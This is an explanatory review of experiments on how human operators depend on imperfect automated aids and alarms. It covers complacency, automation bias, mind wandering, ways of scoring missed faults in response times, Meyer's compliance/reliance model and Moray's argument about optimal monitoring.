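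Other recent experiments cover parts of the question. A 2026 US Army experiment with 17 aviators varied both task load and the automation's reliability (70% or 90%), but mainly to test how closely the aviators' trust in the automation matched their use of it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* crossed an aid's reliability with the difficulty of sorting shapes. Harder shapes make good advice more valuable, but they don't give people a second task to look at while the aid is failing.

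Griffiths and colleagues measured workload in their 2025 air traffic experiment. Among students whose aid resolved conflicts by itself, those with a higher workload than the rest of the sample prevented fewer of the conflicts that the aid missed. This fits the attention account, but because the comparison is between different people, students who found the task hard for other reasons might have both reported more workload and missed more conflicts. The group did not find the same relationship in its earlier experiment.

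### Can too little work have the same effect?

Some researchers would have expected the opposite of what Griffiths and colleagues found. They argue that automation can leave operators with so little to do that their capacity for attention shrinks, or that they stop monitoring properly. One result from Griffiths and colleagues might fit this view. When the aid that resolved conflicts by itself failed, students who were more engaged in the task responded faster.

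In a 2017 review, Gouraud and colleagues link underload to mind wandering, or thinking about things unrelated to the task. Minds wander more during monotonous, easy and long tasks, and the researchers suggest that attention freed by automation may go to unrelated thoughts instead of planning ahead. If so, an operator could miss a failure even with no other work to do. They leave open which comes first, because mind wandering might also make operators more willing to leave the monitoring to the machine.

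Gouraud and colleagues cite an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew the approach to landing in a simulator and answered questions about their thoughts. The pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system. This is good evidence that automation can free attention for unrelated thoughts, but it doesn't establish that the pilots would have missed a failure.

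Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested whether people's minds wander more when automation is more reliable. Sixteen people supervised an autopilot that steered an unmanned aircraft around obstacles, in two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days. The autopilot chose the wrong side and headed for a collision at 40% of the obstacle groups in one session and 7% in the other. About every two minutes, participants answered a questionnaire about where their attention had been, how much they trusted the autopilot and how mentally demanding the work was.

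Participants trusted the reliable autopilot more than the unreliable one, with average ratings of 3.82 and 2.93 out of 5, but neither reliability nor trust had a significant effect on how often their minds wandered to unrelated matters. Time did have an effect, with reports of unrelated thoughts rising from 30% in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten. These results are evidence against the idea that people's minds wander because they trust the automation, although an experiment with 16 participants could easily miss a modest effect. Both sessions were also undemanding, with average mental demand rated 1.66 out of 5 for the reliable autopilot and 1.88 for the unreliable one, so the experiment didn't test what happens when operators are busy.

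Participants detected 92% of the reliable autopilot's errors and 87% of the unreliable one's. (The published text swaps these figures between the sessions, apparently by mistake, since it reports that participants detected 23 errors by an autopilot that made only five.) The more reliable autopilot evidently did not make participants much worse at catching errors. But an orange circle appeared around the obstacle when a collision threatened, which could catch the attention of someone whose mind was wandering. The researchers could not link missed errors to mind wandering, because none of the questionnaires that closely followed a participant's action came after a missed collision.

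The ratings also suggest a problem with measuring workload by asking people. Participants rated the work as less demanding when their minds had wandered than when they were focused. Their pupils were also smaller and they blinked more often, which is consistent with a loss of attention to the screen. A low workload rating may therefore mean that an operator has little to do or has stopped attending to the task.

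Even if boredom makes people miss failures, those misses reflect dependence on automation only if boredom harms people with automation more than people without it. In Thackray and Touchstone's study, students' boredom ratings almost doubled over two hours of watching a radar screen, from 3.1 to 6.1 on a nine-point scale, with no significant difference between those with the aid and those without. The 2018 experiment by Gouraud and colleagues had no group that steered the aircraft by hand, so it can't show whether supervising the autopilot made people's minds wander more than flying would have.

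## What does a slow response to an automation failure measure?

An operator who takes 14 seconds to deal with a fault instead of 8 may have spent the extra 6 seconds looking elsewhere, working out what was wrong, or double-checking before acting. Only some of these delays come from depending on the automation, and we can't tell which occurred from the total time alone.

### The parts of a response

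According to a review by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, Curry and Gai (1976) divided the response to a system failure into detecting it, identifying it and correcting it. Correcting a fault involves both deciding what to do and doing it. An operator may know exactly which valve to close and still be slow to close it, so it's useful to count four parts:

*Response time = noticing + diagnosing + choosing + acting*

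| Part | How dependence could lengthen it | What else could lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The operator looks at the raw data less often | A faint signal, other work, fatigue |
| Diagnosing | The operator has not kept track of the system, or starts from the aid's wrong answer | A hard fault, missing information, surprise, deliberate checking |
| Choosing | The operator waits for a recommendation | Several reasonable options, or a high price for the wrong one |
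| Acting | The operator has to take back control first | Lost practice, slow equipment |

The parts can overlap. An air traffic controller may separate two aircraft before working out why the aid failed to warn about them.

In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) argues that operators respond poorly because they fail to notice the problem, fail to understand it or have lost manual skill. Understanding depends partly on memory, because people remember what they have done themselves better than what they have watched. An operator who leaves the adjustments to automation may therefore know less about the current state of the system, and could notice a fault immediately but still be slow to diagnose it. Wickens notes in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* that people who don't understand what the automation is doing may intervene wrongly,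 too late or not at all. The same lack of understanding can thus appear in the data as an error, a delay or a miss.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) measured some of these parts separately. They had 56 engineering students supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system. A red light signalled every fault, so faults were easy to notice. The students then had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected system by hand during the 60-second repair. The researchers recorded the time to the first repair order, the time to the correct order, and how long the oxygen level stayed outside its safe range.

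One group worked by hand in all five 40-minute blocks. The other three groups worked by hand in the first and last blocks and had an aid in the middle three. One aid only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended actions, and the third carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis.

After two hours with an aid, these students identified faults faster than they had in the first block, probably because of practice. But the students whose aid had carried out the repairs let the oxygen stay out of range slightly longer than before, while the other two aided groups had improved considerably. Manzey and colleagues describe this evidence as weak, but it suggests that the students with the most automation got worse at managing faults rather than identifying them, perhaps because they had not controlled the system by hand for two hours. Years of automated work might erode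 skills further. A single response time would have combined the faster identification with the slower recovery.

### When the aid disappears or gives wrong advice

Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared the effects of missing and wrong advice from an automated aid in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. In earlier comparisons, participants had expected one type of error more than the other, which could have affected how well they handled each. The researchers therefore tested how people responded the first time the aid failed, after it had always been right.

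Participants operated a simulated environmental control system and diagnosed its faults. Some had a diagnostic aid, which worked perfectly for several trials. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis, depending on the group. A control group never had an aid.

While the aid worked, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload, but all three got worse when it failed. Participants whose aid disappeared took longer to respond and were modestly less accurate, while wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of missing advice to complacency and the effect of wrong advice to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without properly checking the evidence. When the diagnosis is missing, people have to find their own instead of accepting a wrong one without further work.

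The abstract of the 2015 experiment gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Manzey and colleagues reported figures for a similar failure, in which the aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had explicitly warned them to check. Only one of the 14 students without an aid (7%) misdiagnosed the same fault. Dependence on the aid therefore raised the misdiagnosis rate by 36 percentage points (approximate 95% confidence interval 16 to 56).

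The delay after missing advice is harder to interpret. An operator who had checked every earlier diagnosis might still wait a few seconds for advice that never came, then need to realise that the aid had gone. Someone who never had an aid would do neither. Those seconds count as an effect of dependence, because the operator would not have lost them without automation, but they aren't evidence that the operator had stopped checking.

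In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) tried to make some participants more attentive before a similar failure by giving them instructions meant to make them feel more engaged and accountable. After several routine faults, a new fault occurred just as the aid stopped working. Diagnosis and management became significantly worse, but the instructions made comparatively little difference. Either inattention was not the main problem, or the instructions did little to change how closely participants monitored the system.

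### Fast responses can be the worst ones

People tend to make more errors when they respond faster, which researchers call the speed–accuracy trade-off. When an automated aid gives wrong advice, this trade-off can make the most dependent operator look like the best one. Suppose an aid wrongly blames a leaking valve. One operator accepts the diagnosis after 5 seconds, while another compares the readings and finds the real cause after 25 seconds. A researcher who looks only at time will conclude that the second operator handled the failure worse.

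In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023), participants searched for targets with the help of cues in an augmented reality headset, and some of the cues were wrong. The imperfect cues had no effect on response time, but accuracy was much lower when the cue was wrong, so response times alone would have been misleading. Participants may have followed the cues blindly, or distrusted them and made their own mistakes. Comparing accuracy under wrong cues with accuracy under no cues would help distinguish these explanations, since people who ignored the cues should do about as well as people who had none.

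Other experiments found that wrong advice made people slower as well as less accurate, so a slow response doesn't show that someone has checked the advice successfully. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, the effect on time (a partial eta-squared of 0.54) was almost as large as the effect on accuracy. *Effects of Automated Diagnostic Tools on Human Performance during Failure Management* (Ung, 2025) found the same pattern in 20 people who used an AI diagnostic tool in a simulated chemical plant. The participants reported less trust in the tool when it failed, but kept following its wrong diagnoses.

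Average response times may differ between experiments because they combine people who accept an aid's advice with people who question it. Manzey and colleagues could separate these groups because students had to click on each reading to see it. When the aid was right, students who would later follow its wrong diagnosis spent as long on each reading as those who would later reject it. When the aid was wrong, only those who rejected its diagnosis slowed down. They probably took longer because they had noticed a contradiction and were trying to resolve it.

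Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a similar experiment that gives a likely reason. Of the 88 students, 11 followed a wrong diagnosis, and five of those had opened all the necessary readings. The researchers then stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Four of the five could not report them correctly, which Reichenbach and colleagues describe as looking without seeing. Of the 77 students who had rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked. An operator can apparently open the right readings and still depend on the aid for the answer.

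Time is also an unreliable measure of how much people check. In the same experiment, students who had seen the aid fail early in the session later opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify its correct diagnoses, against 92.0% for students who had not, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, recorded time, clicks and pages visited as signs of how thoroughly people verified the system's output. In one task, people who had learned that the system could make errors spent 121 seconds on one level of information, against 234 seconds for the control group. But they clicked slightly more often there (33 times against 28) and spent longer on the detailed pages (74 seconds against 48). The shorter time alone would suggest that learning about the errors made people less careful, but the other two measures suggest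 the opposite.

Slow responses can also come from distrust. An operator whose alarm has often been false may delay acting on the next one.

### How missed faults distort response times

Researchers have to decide what to do with people who never respond, and the choice can reverse the result. In an invented example, ten people work without an aid and ten have an aid that misses a fault, and the fault ends after 30 seconds.

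| Group | Seconds until each person reported the fault | People who missed it |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 16, 20, 24 | 1 |
| Aid stays silent | 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 11 | 4 |

One option is to leave out the misses and average the rest. The people with an aid then seem 5.3 seconds faster (8.0 seconds versus 13.3), although four of them never found the fault.

Another option is to enter every miss as 30 seconds. The people with an aid then seem 1.8 seconds slower (16.8 against 15.0). Everyone in that group either found the fault within 11 seconds or missed it entirely, so the difference doesn't show a slight general slowing. It also depends on the time limit. If the fault had lasted 60 seconds and everyone had behaved the same way, with the same five people missing it, the difference would be 10.8 seconds.

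In simulated drone flights that Wickens, Dixon and colleagues ran in 2005, pilots with the miss-prone alarm under heavy workload were 3.3 seconds slower on average than unaided pilots and detected 58% of the faults, against 92%. How to interpret the 3.3 seconds depends on how the averages treat misses. If they leave misses out, counting each miss as 30 seconds would widen the gap to 8.2 seconds. If they already count each miss as 30 seconds, pilots with the alarm took only about 3.7 seconds on average to report the faults they caught, against 9.8 for unaided pilots, and were slower overall only because they missed more.

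Survival analysis avoids having to invent a response time for a miss. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. For those patients, the researchers know only that the survival time is longer than the study lasted. Statisticians call such an observation censored. A missed fault is similar, because the operator had not detected it by the time it ended. Survival analysis records it as "not yet detected at 30 seconds" and estimates the proportion of people who have still not responded at each moment:

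*S(t) = proportion of people who have not detected the fault by time t*

| Time since the fault began | Not yet detected, no aid | Not yet detected, aid silent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 100% | 90% |
| 10 seconds | 70% | 50% |
| 15 seconds | 40% | 40% |
| 20 seconds | 20% | 40% |
| 30 seconds | 10% | 40% |

The group with an aid is ahead at 10 seconds, level at 15 and behind from 20 onwards. This pattern would fit a group in which some people kept checking closely and others left the checking to the aid, but not one in which everyone had become a little slower.

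When every fault has the same time limit, researchers can build this table by counting. If some observations end early, such as when a simulator session stops after 18 seconds, they can use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each person only while they are under observation. Researchers often use the log-rank test to check whether two groups differ, but it can easily miss a difference when one group is ahead early and the other is ahead later, as here.

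Researchers can still legitimately record misses as 30 seconds, the limit, if they describe the result correctly. The averages of 15.0 and 16.8 seconds are how long a fault went undetected, on average, during its first 30 seconds, not how long people took to respond. Each average equals the area under its survival curve up to 30 seconds.

Wrong answers need different treatment from late ones, because an operator who has accepted a false diagnosis may have stopped looking for the real cause. Recording that operator as "not yet correct" and applying the usual method would assume that they were as likely to find the answer later as someone still searching. When the automation gives wrong advice, it is better to report the proportions of people at each moment who have answered correctly, answered wrongly or not answered.

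### When does a delay matter?

A delay does practical harm if it uses up the time available to prevent an accident or other damage:

*Margin = time until harm − time the operator takes − time the equipment takes*

Suppose dependence on automation slows an operator's response to a fault from 8 seconds to 14, and the valve that prevents a tank from overflowing takes 10 seconds to close. If the tank will overflow two minutes after the fault begins, the operator still has 96 seconds to spare. If it will overflow after 20 seconds, the same 6-second delay makes the operator 4 seconds too late, whereas responding in 8 seconds would have left 2 seconds to spare.

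When time is short, the number of people who miss the deadline matters more than the average response time. In the invented example, suppose that harm occurs 30 seconds after the fault begins, and that diagnosing and correcting the fault takes 10 seconds once someone has noticed it. Operators must then notice it within 20 seconds. Eight of the ten people without an aid would do so, but only six of the ten with one. If harm occurred after 20 seconds instead, operators would have only 10 seconds to notice the fault, and five people with an aid would do so, compared with three without.

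Saving a second in one part of the response may also reduce the duration of harm by more or less than a second. In the experiment by Manzey and colleagues, while the aids were working correctly, students with the most automated aid identified faults 7.4 seconds faster than students whose aid only gave a diagnosis, but the oxygen stayed out of range for 39 seconds less. This was partly because the more automated aid also helped to control the system during the repair. The difference in identification time would have been a poor estimate of the difference in time out of range.

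Researchers can also measure the harm directly. Wickens describes an experiment in which people moved a simulated robotic arm by hand, with a guidance line, or with an autopilot. The guidance was correct for six trials, but on the seventh it directed the arm towards a table. People working by hand also received the wrong coordinates, so all three groups faced the same danger. The researchers counted how often the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone. Counting these events avoids having to assign a time to a miss, but someone who stopped the arm just above the table counts the same as someone who corrected its path immediately.

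## Does a slow response mean too much dependence or too little?

A slow response can mean either, so the first step is to find out whether the alarm sounded. An operator who is slow to notice a fault that the alarm missed may have depended on the alarm too much, and needs to check the gauges more often. An operator who is slow to act on a correct alarm may depend on it too little, perhaps because earlier alarms were often false, and needs to respond sooner.

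### Meyer's model

The distinction between relying on an alarm's silence and complying with its alerts comes from Joachim Meyer. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a classification task that resembled running a production plant, with an on-off warning indicator whose validity varied. The students adjusted only partly to the warnings' validity and kept responding to invalid warnings throughout the experiment. Meyer took the results to suggest that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions, compliance and reliance. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer later described them as two forms of response, which separates the behaviour from the attitude of trust.

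If an alarm often misses faults, operators have reason to doubt that its silence means all is well. The model predicts that they will check the raw data more and have less attention left for other work, but still respond at once when the alarm sounds. If the alarm often sounds falsely, operators have reason to doubt its alerts, and the model predicts that they will respond late or not at all. They can still ignore the gauges while it is silent, because an alarm that sounds too readily seldom misses a fault.

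The same response time therefore has opposite meanings in the two situations:

| What the alarm did | A slow response suggests | A fast response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the fault | High reliance | Low reliance |
| Announced the fault | Low compliance | High compliance |

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, interpreted their pilots' response times in this way. To do so, a researcher has to average the announced and missed faults separately. Here is an invented example with ten faults, of which the alarm announces seven and misses three:

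| Operator | Announced faults | Missed faults | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 seconds | 24 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| B | 9 seconds | 10 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| No alarm | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

Operator A acts on every alert and rarely looks at the gauges otherwise. Operator B watches the gauges almost as if there were no alarm. Their overall average response times are identical and slightly better than with manual work, but A's dependence on the alarm adds 14 seconds to A's response when the alarm misses a fault. B has no such delay but also gets almost no benefit from the alarm.

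### Four groups of pilots

Wickens and colleagues tested the model in their 2005 simulated drone flights by recording where pilots looked and how they performed. The false-alarm-prone alarm raised three false alarms and missed one of the ten faults, while the miss-prone alarm raised one false alarm and missed three faults. Faults began either during simple tracking (light load) or while the pilot was inspecting a target (heavy load). Although 39 student pilots took part, the reported statistics imply that the main analyses covered only about 30, or seven or eight in each group.

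| | No alarm | Perfect | False-alarm-prone | Miss-prone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults detected, light load | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Faults detected, heavy load | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, light load | 7.19 s | 2.18 s | 3.02 s | 3.36 s |
| Response time, heavy load | 11.46 s | 4.82 s | 23.28 s | 14.77 s |
| Viewing time on gauges, light load | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
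| Time to first look, heavy load | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

The researchers timed each pilot's first look at the gauges from the start of the fault if the pilot had no alarm, and from the alert otherwise.

Under light load, every alarm helped, even the unreliable ones. Under heavy load, only the perfect alarm did. Subtracting the unaided group's time at each level of load gives these differences, where a minus sign means that pilots with the alarm were faster:

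| Alarm | Light load | Heavy load | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | −5.01 s | −6.64 s | −1.63 s |
| False-alarm-prone | −4.17 s | +11.82 s | +15.99 s |
| Miss-prone | −3.83 s | +3.31 s | +7.14 s |

The extra load turned a 4-second advantage into a 12-second disadvantage for pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm, and more than halved their detection rate. The effect of alarm type on both response time and detection depended significantly on load. The averages appear to pool all the faults, so these differences do not measure how much dependence on the alarm hurt performance.

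### Slow responses to correct alerts

The false-alarm-prone group's delay is fairly easy to interpret. Its alarm missed only one fault in ten, so most of the slow or missing responses must have followed correct alerts. Under heavy load, these pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, compared with 4.5 seconds for pilots with the perfect alarm. They looked only slightly sooner than pilots with no alarm.

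The pilots complied with this alarm too little to detect faults as well as they could have. Nine of its 12 alerts (75%) were correct, and a pilot who checked the gauges promptly after every alert could have caught about nine in ten faults, more than twice the group's detection rate under heavy load.

Yet under light load, the same pilots detected every fault and took 3.02 seconds on average, less than a second longer than pilots with the perfect alarm. So they evidently hadn't decided to ignore the alarm altogether. More likely, they were willing to check a doubtful alert when they had time but put it off when they were inspecting a target.

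Putting off the alerts did not clearly help their other work. All four groups flew the aircraft and reported on the main targets about equally well. During light load, before any fault had occurred, unaided pilots found 89% of the small camouflaged objects, pilots with the perfect alarm 82%, the false-alarm-prone group 75% and the miss-prone group 61%. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but with groups this small, a real effect could easily go undetected.

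### Looking more but detecting less

Under heavy load, pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked at the gauges 4.0 seconds after an alert, about as soon as pilots with the perfect alarm, so the misses had not made them distrust the alerts.

These pilots also seemed less willing to rely on the alarm's silence, as the model predicts. Under light load, they looked at the gauges more than any other group. They looked less at the camera view where the small objects appeared (45.5% of the time, against 58.7% with the perfect alarm), which may be why they found the fewest objects. But under heavy load, they detected far fewer faults than the unaided pilots.

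We can't simply attribute the pilots' low detection rate to too little looking. The viewing shares were measured under light load, so the pilots may have stopped the extra looking when they became busy. They may also have looked at the wrong moments, or looked without taking in the readings, as some of the students who supervised the simulated life-support system did.

The share of faults that the alarm announced may also have contributed. If it announced 70% of the heavy-load faults, a pilot who reported only those would have detected 70%. The group detected only 58%, so either the alarm was silent more often under heavy load or the pilots failed to report some faults that it had announced. Separate results for announced and unannounced faults would show which happened.

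The extra looking with the miss-prone alarm is uncertain. The difference from the unaided pilots (18.6% against 13.0% of viewing time) is significant only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone. The published viewing shares also total more than 100% in every group, from 104% with no alarm to 111% with the miss-prone alarm. Rescaling them to 100% narrows the gap to 16.7% for the miss-prone group against 12.5% for the unaided one. It is safer to conclude that the miss-prone alarm did not reduce looking under light load than that it increased it.

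### What the average times leave open

Wickens and colleagues do not say how missed faults entered the average response times. If they scored each missed fault as 30 seconds, the time limit, the average time for the detected faults would be

*Detected time = (reported average − 30 × proportion missed) / proportion detected*

For the false-alarm-prone group under heavy load, this gives (23.28 − 30 × 0.58) / 0.42 = 14.0 seconds, compared with 3.7 seconds for the miss-prone group and 9.8 seconds for the unaided group.

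If the 30-second scoring is right, pilots with the false-alarm-prone alarm were 4.2 seconds slower than unaided pilots on the faults they detected, while pilots with the miss-prone alarm were 6.1 seconds faster. The miss-prone group would then resemble operator A, quickly reporting the faults the alarm announced but failing to find many of the others. That would suggest high reliance on the alarm under heavy load, although the same pilots had watched the gauges closely under light load.

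If the averages leave out missed faults, the miss-prone group took 14.77 seconds on average for the faults it detected. Its members looked at the gauges within about 4 seconds of an alert, so they must have either spent a long time checking after that first look, which suggests low compliance, or detected many unannounced faults very late, which fits high reliance. Without knowing how missed faults were scored, we can't say which problem the group's slow average reflects.

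The scoring also weakens the researchers' explanation of the false-alarm-prone group's slow responses. On average, this group responded about 19 seconds later than the perfect-alarm group but first looked only 11.5 seconds later. They concluded that pilots spent the other 7.5 seconds (about 7 without rounding) checking the raw data before they responded. But under the 30-second scoring, much of the increase in response time comes from faults that nobody reported, so it can't measure how long pilots spent checking.

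The unaided group's results give another reason for doubt, because its average first look came 19 seconds after a fault began but its average response came after 11.46 seconds. Pilots presumably had to look at the gauges before they could report a fault. Even if they never looked during the 8% of faults they missed, and each of those counted as 30 seconds, the average first look could not be later than about 13 seconds. The two averages therefore probably come from different sets of faults or pilots, so subtracting one from the other may not isolate any part of the response.

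### False alarms can reduce reliance too

The simplest form of the model treats compliance and reliance as independent, so false alarms affect only compliance and misses affect only reliance. *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reported two drone experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, that broadly supported this. With unreliable aids, false alarms were associated with poorer fault detection, and misses with poorer performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were "relatively independent".

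The eye-tracking in the 2005 flights, however, pointed to less dependence on the alarm. The false-alarm-prone group spent 11.3% of its viewing time on the gauges, about twice the share of the perfect-alarm group, although its alarm missed only one fault. If false alarms had reduced only compliance, these pilots should have relied on the alarm's silence almost as much as the perfect-alarm group did. Wickens and colleagues suggested that the false alarms had made the pilots distrust the system in general.

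Dixon and colleagues designed their joystick experiment to test independence more directly. They exposed students to far more errors and used the tracking task to continuously measure attention to other work. Half of the 80 trials contained a fault. The false-alarm-prone aid announced all 40 faults but also raised 32 false alarms, while the miss-prone aid announced only eight faults and raised no false alarms. Both aids were correct on 60% of the trials.

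The aid's misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid took 0.37 seconds to report an announced fault, about the same as students with a perfect aid (0.41 seconds). They also watched the gauge closely enough to report 95% of the faults that the aid missed. They averaged 0.88 seconds over all faults, so they must have taken about 1.0 second on the missed ones, compared with 0.82 seconds for unaided students on all faults. Depending on the aid therefore slowed them by only about 0.2 seconds. But watching the gauge seems to have hurt their tracking. Their average tracking error was 182, compared with at most 131 in the unaided and perfect-aid groups.

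Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to report a fault that the aid had just announced, while unaided students took 0.91 seconds to report the same faults. Because the students with the aid eventually agreed with nearly all its correct alerts, Dixon and colleagues interpreted the delay as double-checking. But these students' answers to false alarms showed that they had become worse at telling faults from normal readings, so the extra time did not make them more accurate than unaided students.

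False alarms also reduced reliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid had an average tracking error of 243, measured before any alert or fault on each trial. Their tracking was significantly worse than that of students with the perfect aid, including on trials with no fault and no alert. Their aid never missed a fault, so they had no need to watch the gauge while the aid was silent and should have tracked just as well.

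Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The frequent sounds may have drawn attention away from tracking. Students may have found false alarms more noticeable and annoying than misses, which led them to think the aid was generally poor instead of doubting only its alerts. Finally, students may have watched the gauge in advance so they could judge the next alert faster. The slow responses count against this third explanation, unless students still needed longer to decide after watching in advance.

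The results could reflect a single attitude, such as general trust in the aid, rather than separate psychological processes of compliance and reliance that influence each other. If false alarms lowered trust more than misses did, and compliance fell only once trust was very low, misses would reduce only reliance, while false alarms would reduce compliance as well. Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot rule out this explanation.

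### When more false alarms did not reduce compliance

Wickens and Colcombe found that making a traffic alert more prone to false alarms could improve performance. One group of 12 student pilots used an alert that produced equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and another 12 used one that produced four false alarms for every miss. The second group distinguished conflicts from safe encounters much better. It also had a lower tracking error (244.7 against 273.7), which is consistent with greater reliance on the absence of an alert.

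The model predicts lower compliance in the second group. With an on-off alert, however, response times suggested that both compliance and reliance were higher. With an alert that could also signal a possible conflict, dependence was slightly lower. The two groups came from separate experiments, and the on-off alert in the second was slightly better at distinguishing conflicts from safe encounters. Wickens and Colcombe doubted that this small difference explained the large improvement, which they left partly unexplained.

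False alarms were also less common there than in the joystick experiment. In the second group, 42 of the on-off alert's 58 warnings were correct (72%), compared with 40 of 72 (56%) for the false-alarm-prone aid that the students used. But the proportion of correct alerts can't be the whole explanation, because it was 75% in the drone flights, where compliance fell sharply under heavy load. Perhaps breaking off a target inspection was harder for the drone pilots than glancing away from tracking was for the other pilots.

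Making operators pay more attention to an unreliable aid may not solve the problem either. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, gave participants an aid for a very difficult target-detection task and varied how much priority they were told to give it. Directing participants' attention to the false-alarm-prone aid made their combined performance with it worse. The reliance and compliance model explained only part of the results.

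### Errors that are equally easy to notice

False alarms may be easier to notice than misses, but that can't fully explain why the two types of error affect behaviour differently. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 participants monitor drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. The researchers matched how noticeable the errors were, but participants still complied more with the miss-prone aid and relied more on the false-alarm-prone one, as Meyer's model predicts.

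False alarms can also reduce reliance, leaving it lower than with a perfect aid but still higher than with a miss-prone one. The students in the joystick experiment showed this pattern. When the aid was correctly silent, they agreed with it 82% of the time if it was miss-prone, 92% if it was prone to false alarms, and 93% if it was perfect. By that measure, false alarms barely affected reliance. Only the tracking errors showed how much attention the students gave the gauge before agreeing that nothing was wrong.

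In the experiment by Jackson and colleagues, the two types of error lowered participants' trust by similar amounts but had opposite effects on behaviour. A fall in general trust therefore does not predict whether an operator will doubt an aid's alerts or its silence. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothesis that people have separate forms of trust in an aid's signals and its non-signals. A general trust rating might not distinguish between them.

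Distrust can also spread from one aid to another. In Jackson's (2026) follow-up master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, participants monitored two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid. They trusted and used a reliable drone less when the other drone was unreliable. An operator may therefore respond slowly to a correct alert because a different machine made errors.

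### The same alarm can affect people differently

Differences between people may explain some of the conflicting results. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, from the US Army Research Laboratory, reports an experiment in which participants looked for hostile targets from a simulated tank while operating a robot and answering questions. Vibrations on a belt and icons on a screen showed the direction of possible targets. Some participants received cues that were prone to false alarms, and others received cues that were prone to misses. A questionnaire divided participants by whether they reported good or poor control of their attention.

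Participants with good attentional control behaved roughly as Meyer's model predicts. They did not fully comply with the false-alarm-prone cues, and they looked for targets that the miss-prone cues had not flagged. Participants with poor attentional control followed the false-alarm-prone cues and detected targets well, but they relied too much on the miss-prone cues and missed targets. They missed more targets when they had to steer the robot remotely than when they only watched its video feed.

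The load result needs replication because only 12 people used the miss-prone cues, and the difference between those with good and poor attentional control was not significant. But the broader pattern suggests that an average across everyone could combine people who depend too much on an aid with people who depend on it too little. Participants with good and poor attentional control rated their trust in the cues about equally, so the questionnaires could not be used to tell the two kinds of people apart.

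## Can a missed failure be consistent with optimal monitoring?

An operator can monitor automation as well as possible and still miss some of its failures. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this argument in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), and Moray developed it in a short paper in 2003. An operator with several tasks can't watch them all continuously, and checking automation that almost never fails takes time from tasks that need it more. The best plan is therefore to check reliable automation rarely. An operator who follows this plan will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the automation fails, and will miss the failure through no fault of their own.

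If Moray and Inagaki are right, researchers can't infer complacency from misses. They have to show that the operator checked less often than was optimal. Moray called operators complacent if they check less than the optimal rate, sceptical if they check more, and "eutactic", or well calibrated, if they check at about that rate.

In an invented example, a fault lasts 10 seconds, and an operator who looks at the gauge during that time always recognises it. Looking every 20 seconds is optimal, because looking more often would interrupt the operator's other tasks too much.

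| Operator | Interval between looks | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 10 seconds | 100% |
| Eutactic | 20 seconds | 50% |
| Complacent | 40 seconds | 25% |

An experimenter who counted only detected faults would rank the sceptical operator first, even though this operator neglects the other work. A single miss is also weak evidence of complacency. The complacent operator misses 75% of faults and the eutactic operator misses 50%, so if an operator is equally likely to be either, one miss raises the probability of complacency only from 50% to 60%.

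### When does a check pay?

A simple decision rule captures the core of the argument. The operator should check when

*chance of a hidden failure × loss from missing it > cost of looking*

Suppose that an operator loses 20 points for missing a failure and 1 point for looking, because looking interrupts other work. If the chance of a hidden failure is 12%, an operator who doesn't look loses 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 points on average, so the operator should look. If the chance is 2%, the average loss from not looking is only 0.4 points, so the operator should attend to something else. The break-even chance is 5%. An operator who looks only when the chance is higher than that, and who faces a 2% chance each time, will never look and will miss every failure that the automation doesn't announce.

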